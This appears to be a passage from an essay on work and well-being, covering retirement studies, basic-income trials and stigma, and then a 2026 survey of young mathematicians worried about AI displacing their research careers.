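Retirement removes the job but leaves most people with an income. In a study published in 2009, Hugo Westerlund and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of the French national gas and electricity company for up to seven years before and seven years after retirement. The share rating their own health as less than good fell from about 19 percent in the year before retirement to 14 percent in the year after. Ratings improved most among people who had worked under poor conditions, and hardly at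 all among those in high grades with undemanding, satisfying jobs.

We would expect this if bad jobs do harm that stops when people leave them. The study compared each person with themselves, so many differences between people can't explain the result. But retired people may judge their health more generously because nobody expects them to be fit for work. The company's employees also had secure jobs and good pensions, so we can infer little from the result about someone pushed out at 58 without a good pension.

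People may also be able to keep the benefits of a job while working much less. In 2019, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used about ten years of British survey data on more than 70,000 people to estimate how many hours of work people need for good mental health. People who moved from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less cut their risk of mental health problems by about 30 percent, and working longer brought no clear further gain. One day of work can't give much structure to the rest of the week, so recognition and contact may matter more than the time structure Jahoda described. However, people who choose a one-day job may differ from those who would have one imposed on them.

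Cash trials show how people respond when they can afford to work less. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported an American trial in 2024 in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50 a month. The $1,000 group worked a little over an hour less each week than the $50 group and were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second.

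A Finnish trial in 2017 and 2018 replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 people with a payment of about the same size, €560 a month, which had no obligations attached and continued if they found work. They worked slightly more than other unemployed people and, in a survey that few people answered, reported better well-being. Since the amount of money barely changed, the difference presumably came from freedom from supervision and the right to keep the payment. The result fits self-determination theory better than a theory in which only income matters.

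### Losing a job alone and working less together

These cases all differ from a society that needs less labour. Someone who loses a job while her neighbours keep theirs loses income and also has to explain why she isn't working. *Is Being Employed Always Better for Mental Wellbeing Than Being Unemployed?* cites research showing that the stigma of unemployment and the damage to health that goes with it are worse when few people are out of work. Retired people don't have these problems, because they have a pension, a respectable status, and friends who are also free on weekdays.

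| Situation | Income | Are others in the same position? | Do people expect them to work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal in the 1930s | Mostly lost | Yes | Yes | Apathy |
| One person laid off | Partly lost | Few | Yes | Mental health usually worsens |
| Refugees given cash | Small, but increased | Yes | The law forbids most jobs | No improvement |
| French retirees | Mostly kept | Yes, at their age | No | Better self-rated health, especially after bad jobs |

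Marienthal shows that being unemployed alongside others is not enough to make unemployment bearable when people are poor and still think of themselves as workers. The refugee camp is harder to reconcile with the hope that income and shared leisure would solve the problem. Hardly anyone there could be ashamed of lacking a formal job, yet cash did little for them and work did a lot. But the camp offered none of the things that make free time worth having, such as somewhere to go.

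The retirees did best, but they had decades of work behind them. A 25-year-old who never gets a first job has no career to look back on and is far below the age at which people are expected to stop working. Nobody has been able to study a whole society of working-age adults who have a decent income and are not expected to work.

If jobs were lost to AI gradually, the people who lost theirs first would suffer most, because stigma is strongest while most others still have work and governments would have had the least time to change benefits. Kamerāde's result suggests that sharing out the remaining hours would do less harm than leaving some people with full-time jobs and others with none, if employers could be persuaded to share them.

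### Expecting to lose the work

The prospect of gaining or losing a job can affect people before anything changes. In Gramatneusiedl, unemployed people still waiting for their guaranteed jobs seemed to have higher well-being than similar people in nearby towns without the programme, though only about a third of the people in those towns answered the survey. Expecting to lose work may have the opposite effect, since Finns who feared replacement by technology were less satisfied with their jobs.

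The evidence on whether AI is already reducing employment among young people is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, while Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

Young mathematicians have had an especially sudden warning, because AI began solving well-known open problems during 2026. Three MIT doctoral students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) report the main results.

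| | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a post that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people said very unhappy and 6 said very happy.

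Radar Digital reports the researchers' caution that participation was voluntary and the sample not representative, so these figures don't describe mathematicians in general. People who are upset about AI also have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. The 70 percent is the share of people who lowered their estimated chance of staying, and it doesn't show by how much they lowered it. If they had all lowered it by 5 percentage points and the optimists had raised theirs by 5, the average would have fallen by only 3 points. If the changes were 30 points each way, it would have fallen by 18.

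Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists for *Before the Exodus?* (2026), shortly after major changes to American research funding began in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, and the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier was 22 percentage points higher. Young academics are therefore easily discouraged by bad news about jobs, and part of the mathematicians' gloom may have nothing to do with AI. In DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey of mathematicians, one respondent points out that a university could pay $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher or give a professor $2,000 of AI use.

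But the survey also points to a loss that a secure job would not make up for. Mathematical research is very different from Theo's job, because researchers largely choose their own problems and methods. DeepTech reports that more than half would rather leave the field if research came down to digesting and explaining AI's proofs. This is surprising, because when asked why they had chosen mathematics, they ranked solving problems third, behind understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty.

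One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and you can cross safely, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't understand why the bridge has to be where it is. If that is right, understanding comes largely from the search, and reading a finished proof is a poor substitute. Similarly, the students who could only approve a story that ChatGPT had written took less pride in it. Some respondents say professors already send them AI-generated proofs and ask them to check the details.

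Respondents also raised practical objections. They doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of young people to explain what machines had proved, and expected AI to take over the explaining too. They also described competition as a kind of compulsion to use AI. More than 60 percent of those who use AI in research pay for it themselves, and about 17 percent of all respondents spend $200 a month on it. DeepTech suggests they do so mostly from fear of falling behind. Although no employer ordered them to use the software, they have less say over how they work because their rivals use it.

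Not every mathematician feels this way. A few months earlier, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and found many of them optimistic. Those conversations came before some of the year's largest results, and the survey came before Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI in November.

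In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians should move from an "ownership culture", which takes pride in being first and in publication records, to one that takes pride in understanding, judgement and communication. They also propose that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. This would protect self-worth better than reassurance would, because a young researcher's deep understanding of a proof would then count in hiring. Some respondents dismissed the new role as a comfortable idea for professors with permanent posts. Its appeal to everyone else depends on whether universities change how they hire before the current postdocs' contracts run out.
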